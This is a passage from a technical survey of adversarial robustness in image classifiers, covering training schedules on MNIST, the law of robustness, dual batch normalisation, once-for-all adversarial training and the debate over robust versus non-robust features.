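| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, radius 0.3 | Under PGD, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| Radius 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Radius raised gradually to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

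The architecture could therefore represent a boundary that is robust at 0.4 for most test digits, and training from random weights failed because the optimisation did not find one. Starting from the weights of a network with standard training did not work either.

To see why the starting weights matter, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along the straight line from those weights to the final ones. From a random start, the curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones, so a gradient method could get stuck. From the robust start, the curve was close to convex. A single line through such a high-dimensional space is weak evidence, but the plots fit the results.

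The 90% figure held under PGD with up to 2,000 steps, transfer attacks and 100 million random perturbations per image. The same training method at a radius of 0.5 seemed to give about 80%, which should be impossible because an attacker can turn every image grey at that radius. Stronger versions of PGD cut that figure to between 14% and 20%, so the apparent robustness was only gradient masking. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. Continuing training at 16/255 from weights trained at 8/255 raised accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%.

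*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar collapse in wide, fully connected networks on artificial data. The two classes alternate in five bands along each simple coordinate and seven along each more complex one. At small radii, the adversarially trained networks used only the simple coordinates. Once the radius reached the margin of those coordinates, a fully robust classifier had to combine both kinds of coordinate, and training produced networks with 50% accuracy on both clean and attacked data.

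None of this settles why Mądry and colleagues' small networks collapsed. At a radius of 0.3, larger networks succeed from random weights, which suggests that the small ones lacked capacity. But wider networks are often easier to optimise too, so the experiment changed both capacity and ease of optimisation. A good test would be to raise the radius gradually on the small networks, which Shaeiri and colleagues did not try. Success would show that optimisation was the problem, while another collapse would make a lack of capacity more likely.

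Shaeiri and colleagues proved that finding the most robust classifier is NP-hard even with exact knowledge of the data distribution, so no efficient algorithm can find it for every distribution unless P = NP.

### Do robust classifiers exist for real images?

No network, however large, could be both accurate and robust if many images of different classes lay within 2ε of each other, because the boxes of allowed inputs around them would overlap. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of the ImageNet classes.

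| Dataset | Twice the usual radius (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε if we leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST distances are also greater than twice the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. At a radius of 0.4, the boxes around the closest pair of training digits with different labels overlap, so no classifier could be perfectly robust on the training set. Shaeiri and colleagues' result shows, however, that most digits are farther from those of other classes.

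Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest fᵢ. For an input x from class y, the value for y is 0 and the value for every other class is at least 2. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the value for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The prediction is therefore still correct. The proof works in any norm.

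The theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the classifier, which depends on the location of every member of every class. Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks are large enough by training some with access to the test images. This would invalidate a test of learning, but it is a fair way to study what the architecture can represent. Robust accuracy on MNIST was 99.98% at a radius of 0.1. With the 40-layer ResNet and a radius of 0.031, it was 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10.

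When the same ResNet learned from the CIFAR-10 training images alone, its accuracy under attack was about 93% on those images but only 43.5% on new ones. The shortfall therefore comes mostly from poor generalisation rather than an inability to fit a robust boundary around a given set of pictures. We still cannot conclude that the architecture can represent a robust boundary for all the images the distribution could produce, because a network can fit 60,000 pictures in ways that would not extend to millions more.

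### When simple classifiers cannot be robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks for which a simple classifier can be accurate but any robust classifier must provably be complex.

In one example, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input has n coordinates. Each coordinate equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add up the coordinates and output the sign of the sum. With n = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost always right. Random noise of up to 0.5 in each coordinate hardly affects it. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same limit can shift the sum by 50,000, which is enough to reverse the sign of a typical sum.

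No other choice of weights solves the problem. Nakkiran's proof implies that every linear classifier misclassifies at least about 11% of inputs under this attack, however large n is. Using fewer coordinates makes a classifier less vulnerable but also less accurate. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack.

A robust classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes the attack completely, and then takes the sum. Two ReLUs per coordinate are enough for the rounding, because

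ReLU(2t + 1) − ReLU(2t − 1) − 1

equals 1 for every t of at least 0.5 and −1 for every t of at most −0.5. One hidden layer thus turns a fragile rule into a robust one, much as the thresholds in the adversarially trained MNIST network remove small changes to dark pixels. For a closely related distribution, Shaeiri and colleagues proved that rounding gives the best possible robust accuracy at every ℓ∞ radius below 1. Linear classifiers face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on this task, but the task itself does not impose one.

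In Nakkiran's other example, a robust classifier needs far more than one extra layer. Let z be a string of n bits and g a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The input is the number εg(z) followed by the bits of z, and the label is g(z). A classifier that reads only the first number is perfect on clean data. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius ε can set that number to ε/2 whatever the label is, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. The classifier can recover the bits by rounding as long as ε is below 0.5.

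Counting functions shows how large that classifier may have to be. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions g. A network architecture with p weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^(32p) of them, so it needs at least 2ⁿ/32 weights to be able to represent every g. For n = 100 this is about 4 × 10²⁸ weights, while the accurate but fragile classifier needs only a single threshold.

Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but adds that g need only be too hard for networks of the size in use. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a similar construction to show that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a given amount of data. These examples prove that robustness can require much more capacity than accuracy, but we cannot infer from them whether it does for photographs.

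### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a limit on robustness that applies to almost any architecture. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the largest ratio of the change in f's output to the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. If f(x) = 1 and the decision boundary is where f = 0, a Lipschitz constant of L guarantees that the boundary is at least 1/L away from x, so a small constant means a robust boundary.

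Suppose that f has p parameters and learns from n examples with d numbers each. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, so that on average a part σ² of their variance is unpredictable from the input. If the mean squared error of f on the training data is below σ² by at least η, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ c · (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

where c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all functions in the architecture at once, so no training method can get around it.

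The proof requires noise in the labels, weights that are not astronomically large, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry implies that either the set of inputs where the function is near +1 or the set where it is near −1 has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n labels, many inputs have to land in that rare set, which happens with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²). An architecture with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, if we ignore logarithmic factors.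 For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With 470,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is 10. Reducing it to 1 takes 47 million parameters, a hundred times as many. A fit that is accurate but not necessarily smooth needs only about as many parameters as there are images. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit when the inputs are well spread out. One can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, using the parameters to record each point's position and label.

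Bubeck and Sellke then compared the law with the results of Mądry and colleagues. They assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. This gives about 1 to 10 million parameters, while the MNIST networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. The comparison is, as they say, "highly speculative", because the law concerns ℓ2 distances and errors on noisy training labels, while the experiment measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images with very clean labels. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

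A large p makes a smooth function possible, but the law does not imply that training will find one. Yang and colleagues estimated the steepness of their CIFAR-10 networks near test images as the largest change in output per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input. The average was 426 after standard training and 26 after adversarial training, with the same number of parameters. The law's lower bound depends only on network size and data, so it cannot explain this difference.

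The assumption of noise is also essential. Without it, a small network might be able to fit the data perfectly with a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that a similar law holds without noise, but expect that proving it would require considering the training algorithm's behavior as well as what the architecture can represent. With noise, one could avoid the law by stopping training before the network's error falls below the noise level. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not avoid the law in a similar way.

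Related results reach similar conclusions by different methods. Bubeck and Sellke cite a theorem by Gao and colleagues that if an architecture can robustly fit any labels on any set of n well-separated points, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the architecture can label in every possible way. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) works out explicit constants and covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies networks whose weights have no size limit, a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

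### How a boundary can be both flatter and more complex

Paiton and colleagues found that robust boundaries are flatter near the images. These boundaries can still be more complicated overall, as Mądry and colleagues expected, because curvature and the number of flat pieces are different properties. For example, a regular polygon with 100 sides turns by only 3.6 degrees at each corner, while two lines that meet at a right angle turn by 90 degrees.

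Moving a boundary away from the data can also flatten it without making it simpler. If the boundary is a sphere centred on an isolated image, its curvature is 10 at a radius of 0.1 and 2 at a radius of 0.5, but it still has to go all the way round the image.

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for places where robustness requires extra flat pieces. Their method uses only the data and ℓ2 distances:

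1. Take a training image x with d numbers and find its d nearest neighbours from another class. A single flat boundary can separate x from all of them.
2. Among all weighted averages of these neighbours, find the one closest to x. Call it x̄.
3. Compare the distance from x to x̄ with half the distance from x to its nearest neighbour.

If x̄ is closer than that half-distance, a ball around x can reach x̄ without reaching halfway to any neighbour. A flat boundary then can't separate the whole ball from all the neighbours, so a robust boundary has to bend. The threshold for the whole dataset is the smallest distance from any x to its x̄. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.578, while half the smallest distance between classes is 1.375. At ℓ2 radii between these values, a robust boundary needs extra pieces, provided that x̄ belongs to the same class as x. On MNIST the threshold is 1.654, which is larger than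 half the smallest distance between classes (1.199), so the method can't be used to prove that a robust boundary needs extra pieces there.

Kienitz and colleagues next examined thirteen robust CIFAR-10 networks and copies of the same architectures retrained on clean images. They used the 132 points x̄ that lie less than 1.375 from their images x. For the four pairs of networks in their main table, the robust networks gave x̄ the same class as x in 79% to 94% of cases, and the standard networks did so in 50% to 62%. The researchers conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. This evidence is indirect because they did not count the pieces of any trained network's boundary. The 132 points also cover very little of that boundary.

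*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also found that adjusting image classifiers to compute more complex functions generally raised their accuracy under PGD, FGSM and two other gradient-based attacks. Simpler functions sometimes did better under Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores. Some of the gain under the gradient-based attacks might therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker, rather than from a boundary that is farther from the inputs.

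### Label noise and the choice of representation

Most of the 132 points x̄ are blurred pictures without a recognisable object. Adversarial training at a radius that includes these pictures introduces a form of label noise, because it gives definite labels to images that have none. Kienitz and colleagues cite *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, by Sanyal and colleagues, for the finding that label noise makes networks less robust.

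Extra capacity can reduce robustness under standard training by allowing the network to fit labeling mistakes that a smaller one would have to ignore. Suppose that one picture among many cats is mislabeled "dog". A network that fits every training label has to put a small "dog" region around that picture, and any cat within ε of the region becomes vulnerable. Clean accuracy hardly drops, because few test images fall inside the region. The law of robustness also suggests that fitting mistakes reduces robustness, since its bound on steepness grows as the training error falls further below the noise level.

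The effect depends on where the noisy labels are. Kienitz and colleagues added about 26,600 ambiguous CIFAR-10 points to the training set, each with the label of the image x it came from. Accuracy fell on clean test images, and it fell from 69.1% to 64.7% on images with defocus blur, but it rose from 52.1% to 60.0% on images with Gaussian noise. A likely reason is that an ambiguous point with the label of x pushes the boundary away from x, whereas a mislabelled image in the middle of another class pulls the boundary into that class.

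Kienitz and colleagues also cite Sanyal and colleagues' paper, among others, for the finding that networks tend to classify by simple features. The last layer of a network is usually linear, so the shape of the boundary in the input space depends on the representation, the features that the earlier layers compute. In Nakkiran's example with 100,000 coordinates, classifying by the sign of the sum is fragile on the raw coordinates but robust once they are rounded. A network with 200,000 hidden ReLUs is large enough to do the rounding, but the raw sum already classifies the clean data almost perfectly, so standard training does little to favor rounding.

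## Can one set of weights hold both a robust and a non-robust classifier?

A robust classifier and a non-robust one with the same architecture can share some of their weights. Several groups have trained a single network with a setting that the user can adjust to favor clean accuracy or robustness, while most of the weights stay the same.

"Learning both" could also have a stronger meaning, that one fixed function is robust and non-robust at once. This is impossible for the same inputs, norm and ε. With the weights and the setting fixed, the network gives one answer at every point, so around a correctly classified image, either some point within ε gets a wrong answer or no point does. A fixed classifier can still be robust around some images but not others, at a small ε but not a large one, or in one norm but not another.

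For the same reason, we cannot credit a network with the clean accuracy of one setting and the robust accuracy of another. The user has to choose the setting before knowing whether an attacker has altered the image. A detector could choose instead, but the detector and the network would then form one fixed function of the image, and an attacker could search for a perturbation that defeats the combination.

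*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes a network that adjusts itself to each image in this way. Small extra networks use the image's features to rescale later ones. After adversarial training, the network was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than ordinary networks with 1.5 times as many parameters. The extra networks add capacity to a single classifier, and the user has no setting to change.

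In the linear example with data points z and −z, changing a single number can switch the classifier between robust and non-robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Let a be the first coordinate of the input and b the sum of the other 100, each multiplied by 0.2. The classifier outputs the sign of a + s·b, so the weights inside a and b stay fixed and only s changes. Setting s = 1 gives the weights z, and s = 0 gives (1, 0, …, 0). The ℓ∞ distance from z to the boundary is (1 + 4s)/(1 + 20s), which exceeds 0.25 once s drops below 0.75.

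### Once-for-All Adversarial Training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, put a switch of this kind into deep image classifiers. Their method, OAT, starts from a loss that many versions of adversarial training use:

(1 − λ) · (loss on the clean image) + λ · (loss on the attacked image)

Standard training corresponds to λ = 0 and Mądry and colleagues' method to λ = 1. Normally λ is fixed before training, so every new compromise between clean and robust accuracy requires another network. OAT makes λ an input to the network. A training step goes as follows:

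1. Draw a batch of images and, for each image, a value of λ from the set 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Turn each λ into a vector of 128 numbers and pass it to small auxiliary networks. They output a scale γ and a shift β for each channel (the output of one filter).
3. Replace each channel h by γh + β, after every batch normalisation layer. This operation is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM.
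4. Attack each image with PGD while holding its λ fixed, and use the same λ to weight the two losses.

The attack took seven steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network learns to behave differently for different values of λ, and after training the user can choose any λ between 0 and 1.

The first version did not work well. On SVHN, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy almost unchanged, between 61.81% and 62.62%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. The network had fitted the attacked images and made little use of λ.

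To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at fixed values of λ and compared their batch normalisation statistics, the running mean and variance of each channel. In the last batch normalisation layer, the statistics for all non-zero values of λ largely overlapped, but those for λ = 0 were far from the rest, even from those for λ = 0.1. They concluded that clean and adversarial features were too different to share one set of statistics.

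They therefore gave each layer two batch normalisations, one for λ = 0 and one for every other value, a design called dual BN. On SVHN, the resulting network had 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy at its most robust setting, and 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy at its most accurate setting. At values of λ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, it did about as well as networks trained separately for those values.

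An experiment that excluded λ = 0 supports the idea that this value caused the problem. With single batch normalisation and only non-zero values of λ, the CIFAR-10 network came within 0.5 percentage points of the separately trained networks. But its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% with dual batch normalisation.

### Comparison with separately trained networks

Later methods change the weights instead of the features. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) introduced FLOAT, which adds scaled random noise to the weights in the robust setting and uses dual BN. In *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023), Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues introduced SMART, which combines this with masks that switch off different weights in the two settings. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34.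 Parameter counts are relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | Clean accuracy, λ = 0 | Under PGD, λ = 0 | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 | Under PGD, λ = 1 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 94.81% | 0.84% | 87.43% | 55.72% | 1 per value of λ |
| OAT | 92.82% | 21.72% | 88.15% | 53.67% | 1.47 |
| FLOAT | 95.22% | 21.97% | 89.01% | 56.31% | 1 |
| SMART | 95.26% | 19.36% | 89.04% | 57.84% | 0.54 |

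The OAT figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, so they may understate how well OAT can perform. Still, at λ = 1, all three adjustable networks perform nearly as well as the separately trained one, or better.

At λ = 0, none of the three reproduces the classifier that standard training gives. All three keep about 20% accuracy under PGD, whereas the standard network has less than 1%. Sharing weights with a robust classifier seems to make the classifier at λ = 0 somewhat robust too, although a stronger attack might reduce that advantage.

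SMART's masks can also be used to test whether sharing weights lowers accuracy. Both settings use all the weights in the early layers, and each uses half of the weights in the later layers. When the two halves had no weights in common, the robust setting reached 84.60% clean accuracy and 51.56% under PGD. When they overlapped on a quarter of all positions, it reached 89.04% and 57.84%, even though the two settings together used fewer weights. Some of the weights evidently worked well for both classifiers. The parameter count of 0.54 appears to cover one setting at a time, because the two overlapping halves together occupy three quarters of the positions in the later layers.

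### What the switch has to change

Batch normalisation does two things to a channel x. It subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift:

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Dual BN duplicates both the statistics (μ and σ) and the learned parameters (γ and β), so we can't tell from its success which of them matter. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) duplicated each pair separately. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images. Their tests at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 included AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that need no manual tuning and often succeed where PGD alone fails.

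| What each setting has of its own | Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only one | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | Robust | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | Clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Scales and shifts | Robust | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Scales and shifts | Clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
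| Statistics | Robust | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

Separate scales and shifts are enough to produce two different classifiers. One is accurate but has almost no robustness, much like a network with standard training, while the other classifies nearly half of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Separate statistics alone also prevent the collapse under AutoAttack, but at this radius both settings are equally robust, so changing the statistics does not switch between a robust and a non-robust classifier. At a radius of 16/255, the clean setting lost all its robustness, but the robust setting reached only 10.64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

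These results weaken Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the first OAT network failed. If adversarial images needed their own statistics, normalising them with statistics from clean images should reduce accuracy on them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way at 16/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% for ordinary dual BN. In the network trained at 8/255, they also kept the scales and shifts of the robust setting but recomputed the statistics on clean images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly to 46.55%.

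Earlier work on dual BN reported a large gap between clean and adversarial statistics, but it measured the two with different scales and shifts. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap almost vanished when both kinds of image passed through the same scales and shifts. The plot that motivated OAT's fix has a similar weakness, because each value of λ had its own network. The statistics at λ = 0 may differ from the rest more because the weights differed than because the images did.

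Zhang and colleagues propose instead that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks competing for the same weights. Competing tasks are usually given separate final layers, so they trained a ResNet-18 at 16/255 with ordinary batch normalisation and two output layers, each a linear classifier on the same features. One output layer was 91.43% accurate on clean images and 1.30% accurate under AutoAttack. The other was 60.72% and 16.50% accurate, respectively. One representation can therefore support both a fragile and a partly robust linear classifier, although Dual BN separated the two settings more fully.

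A network without a switch is limited to a single compromise between clean and robust accuracy. At 16/255, the ResNet-18 with a single batch normalisation reached 93.70% on clean images, 29.86% under PGD and 0.48% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was false. Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked version. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 23.60% and lowered clean accuracy to 68.86%.

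*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate output layers, but assigns them by network width. It builds on an extension of OAT that can run with only some of its channels to save computation. Each width gets its own output layer, which all values of λ at that width share. On CIFAR-10, with eight widths in one ResNet-34, this raised clean accuracy by up to 4.71 percentage points and robust accuracy by up to 7.71, with generally larger gains for the narrower networks. This is evidence that networks of different widths interfere with each other when they share an output layer, but it does not show whether clean and robust settings do.

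### A setting for the perturbation radius

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses ε itself as the setting. Its network, TCN, converts ε into scales and shifts for its channels, much as OAT does with λ. During training, each image comes with a radius of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 (out of 255), which the attack uses. The extra parts add 4.6% to the parameter count of a ResNet-18.

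The next table compares the TCN on CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-18s, each trained for one radius. In each column, the ResNet-18 was trained for the attacker's radius, and the TCN is set to that same radius.

| ℓ∞ radius (out of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, PGD | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| TCN, PGD | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
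| Separate networks, AutoAttack | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| TCN, AutoAttack | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Under PGD, TCN matches or beats the best separate network at every non-zero radius. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 8, however, it is 6 percentage points worse than the separate network, and with a larger WideResNet the gap grows to 13 points (24.47% against 37.51%). These AutoAttack results, which are Hou and Liu's own, contradict their claim that TCN matches or beats the best separate network at every radius and under every attack. Some of TCN's robustness under PGD is therefore probably gradient masking.

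This does not show that sharing weights always reduces robustness. Zhang and colleagues' dual BN network reached 46.19% under AutoAttack, higher than either of Hou and Liu's networks, with the same type of architecture and the same dataset and radius. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, but it shows that a network with a switch can be robust to strong attacks. The OAT, FLOAT and SMART figures above come from PGD alone and may be too high.

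TCN's settings also influence one another. With ε set to 0, it kept 11.68% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 8, while the standard network fell to 0%. With ε set to 8, it classified 87.44% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.07% for the network trained only at that radius. A user who doesn't know the attacker's radius still has to guess which ε to set, a problem Hou and Liu leave to future work.

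The same idea has had some success outside image classification. Hou and Liu trained a text classifier for news articles and attacked it by replacing words with similar ones. Under the strongest attack, TCN was 19.8% accurate, compared with 7.9% for a model with standard training and 23.3% for a model trained against that attack.

### One network or two?

The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million parameters. Its channels have fewer than 10,000 batch normalisation scales and shifts in total, so a second set adds less than 0.1%. A second output layer, with 512 inputs and ten classes, adds 5,130 parameters, or about 0.05%. A network that switches between two sets of batch normalisation parameters or two output layers is therefore, by parameter count, one network with a small addition. OAT is less clear-cut, because its auxiliary networks bring the total to 1.47 times the size of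 an ordinary ResNet-34.

The network behaves as two classifiers with two decision boundaries. A small difference in parameters can have a large effect because each scale acts on a channel across the whole image, which affects every later layer. In TCN, the reported scale for each layer fell by only about 0.005 to 0.036 as ε rose from 0 to 8.

Hou and Liu also measured how much TCN's features and outputs change between settings on clean images. The intermediate features of a standard network and a separate network trained at a radius of 8 differed 1.5 to 3.7 times as much as those of the corresponding TCN settings, but the outputs differed only 1.14 times as much. TCN thus seems to produce quite different outputs from similar intermediate features. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, though, because two separately trained networks may compute the same features but order their channels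 differently.

These experiments show that robust and fragile classifiers can share more than 99.9% of their weights. They do not show that a network with standard training contains a robust classifier that only needs the right scales and shifts, because in every network with a switch described here, the shared weights learned from adversarial examples throughout training.

### Robust subnetworks in random weights

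A stronger claim appears in Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*. They report that randomly initialised networks contain subnetworks with "inborn robustness", which need no training of the weights. Their method sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at their random values:

1. Give every weight a score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
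3. Attack the resulting subnetwork with PGD.
4. Adjust the scores to lower the loss on the attacked images, and return to step 2.

The choice to keep or remove a weight has no useful gradient, so the method updates the scores as if the network had used them directly. This approximation is called straight-through estimation.

On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues kept 20% of the weights of a randomly initialized ResNet-18. Compared with the full network after adversarial training, this subnetwork's accuracy was only 2.08 percentage points lower under a 20-step PGD attack and 2.43 points lower on clean images. A subnetwork with 10% of the weights of a larger WideResNet had 60% fewer parameters than the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but was 1.14 points more accurate under attack and 1.72 points more accurate on clean images.

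The results extend to ImageNet. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a subnetwork with a quarter of the weights of a random ResNet-101 was 60.56% accurate on clean images and 40.65% under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size reached 56.25% and 37.09%. The method did worse when it kept more than 60% of the weights, because the subnetwork was close to the original random network, whose accuracy is near chance. It also failed when it could remove only whole channels.

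Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that robustness does not require adversarial training of the weights. Their search still minimises the worst-case loss on labelled images, as adversarial training does, but it adjusts the mask instead of the weights. The mask can hold a lot of information, since there are about 2 to the power of 8 million ways to keep 20% of 11.2 million weights. The robust subnetwork exists before the search in that its weights already have the right values, but the search uses adversarial examples to select it from these many subnetworks.

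In the linear example, one fixed set of weights contains both a robust and a non-robust classifier, and the training objective determines which one we get. Suppose we leave the weights z unchanged and keep the first coordinate together with k of the other 100. The score at z is 1 + 0.04k on clean data, so the clean loss is lowest when we keep all 100 small coordinates. After the worst ℓ∞ change of 0.25, the score is 0.75 − 0.01k, so the adversarial loss is lowest when we remove them all.

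### Moving between standard and robust weights

If two networks have the same architecture, we can average their weights. In the linear example, the average of z and (1, 0, …, 0) has a first weight of 1 and 100 weights of 0.1. Its boundary is 3/11, or about 0.27, from z in the ℓ∞ norm, so the classifier is robust at 0.25. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is about 2.12, slightly less than the 2.24 for the weights z. The average can keep most of the advantages of both classifiers because the two kinds of robustness concern different norms.

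This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because the same function can have many different sets of weights. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x. Swapping the two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. If we average the weights from before and after the swap, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. An average of a standard and a robust network could therefore fail even if each worked well, unless their units happen to correspond.

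SMART avoids this problem because its two settings start from the same weights. The robust setting adds noise to those weights, multiplied by a learned factor for each layer. At test time, Kundu and colleagues scaled the noise in proportion to λ, which moves the weights along a straight line. The network had trained only at λ = 0 and λ = 1, yet at 0.2 and 0.7 it performed about as well as networks trained separately for those values. The network switches to its other batch normalisation as soon as λ exceeds zero, so the path from the clean classifier to the robust one is not continuous. Adversarial training had also already shaped the weights at the robust end.

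## Do the two kinds of training make networks use different features?

Networks with the same architecture can rely on different patterns in an image depending on how they are trained. In the linear example with data points z and −z, gradient descent on clean data gives weight to all 101 coordinates, while the adversarial loss at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 favours the first coordinate alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that deep image classifiers differ in a similar way, because photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

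### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and −1, two averages over the data distribution describe a feature:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

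A feature is useful if the first average is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

In the linear example, the first coordinate always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.25 can lower this only to 0.75, so its robust usefulness is 0.75. Each small coordinate equals 0.2 times the label, so we multiply it by 5 to give it a variance of one. Its usefulness is then also 1, but its robust usefulness is 5 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.25.

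A classifier in this framework outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, since the final layer is a linear classifier. The standard loss rewards any useful feature, robust or not, while the adversarial loss penalises features that the attacker can reverse. These properties of the losses do not determine which features gradient descent learns first.

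Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, both point out a weakness in the definition. It also covers a robust feature with a useless, fragile term added. In the linear example, the second and third coordinates are always equal on clean data, so x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₃) equals the first coordinate on both data points and has a usefulness of 1. An attacker with radius 0.25 can lower this to −4.25, so the definition counts the function as a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust first coordinate. Nakkiran therefore considers the definition vacuous. Ilyas and colleagues accept that it is too broad, but argue that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definition can express.

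### A data model with one robust feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

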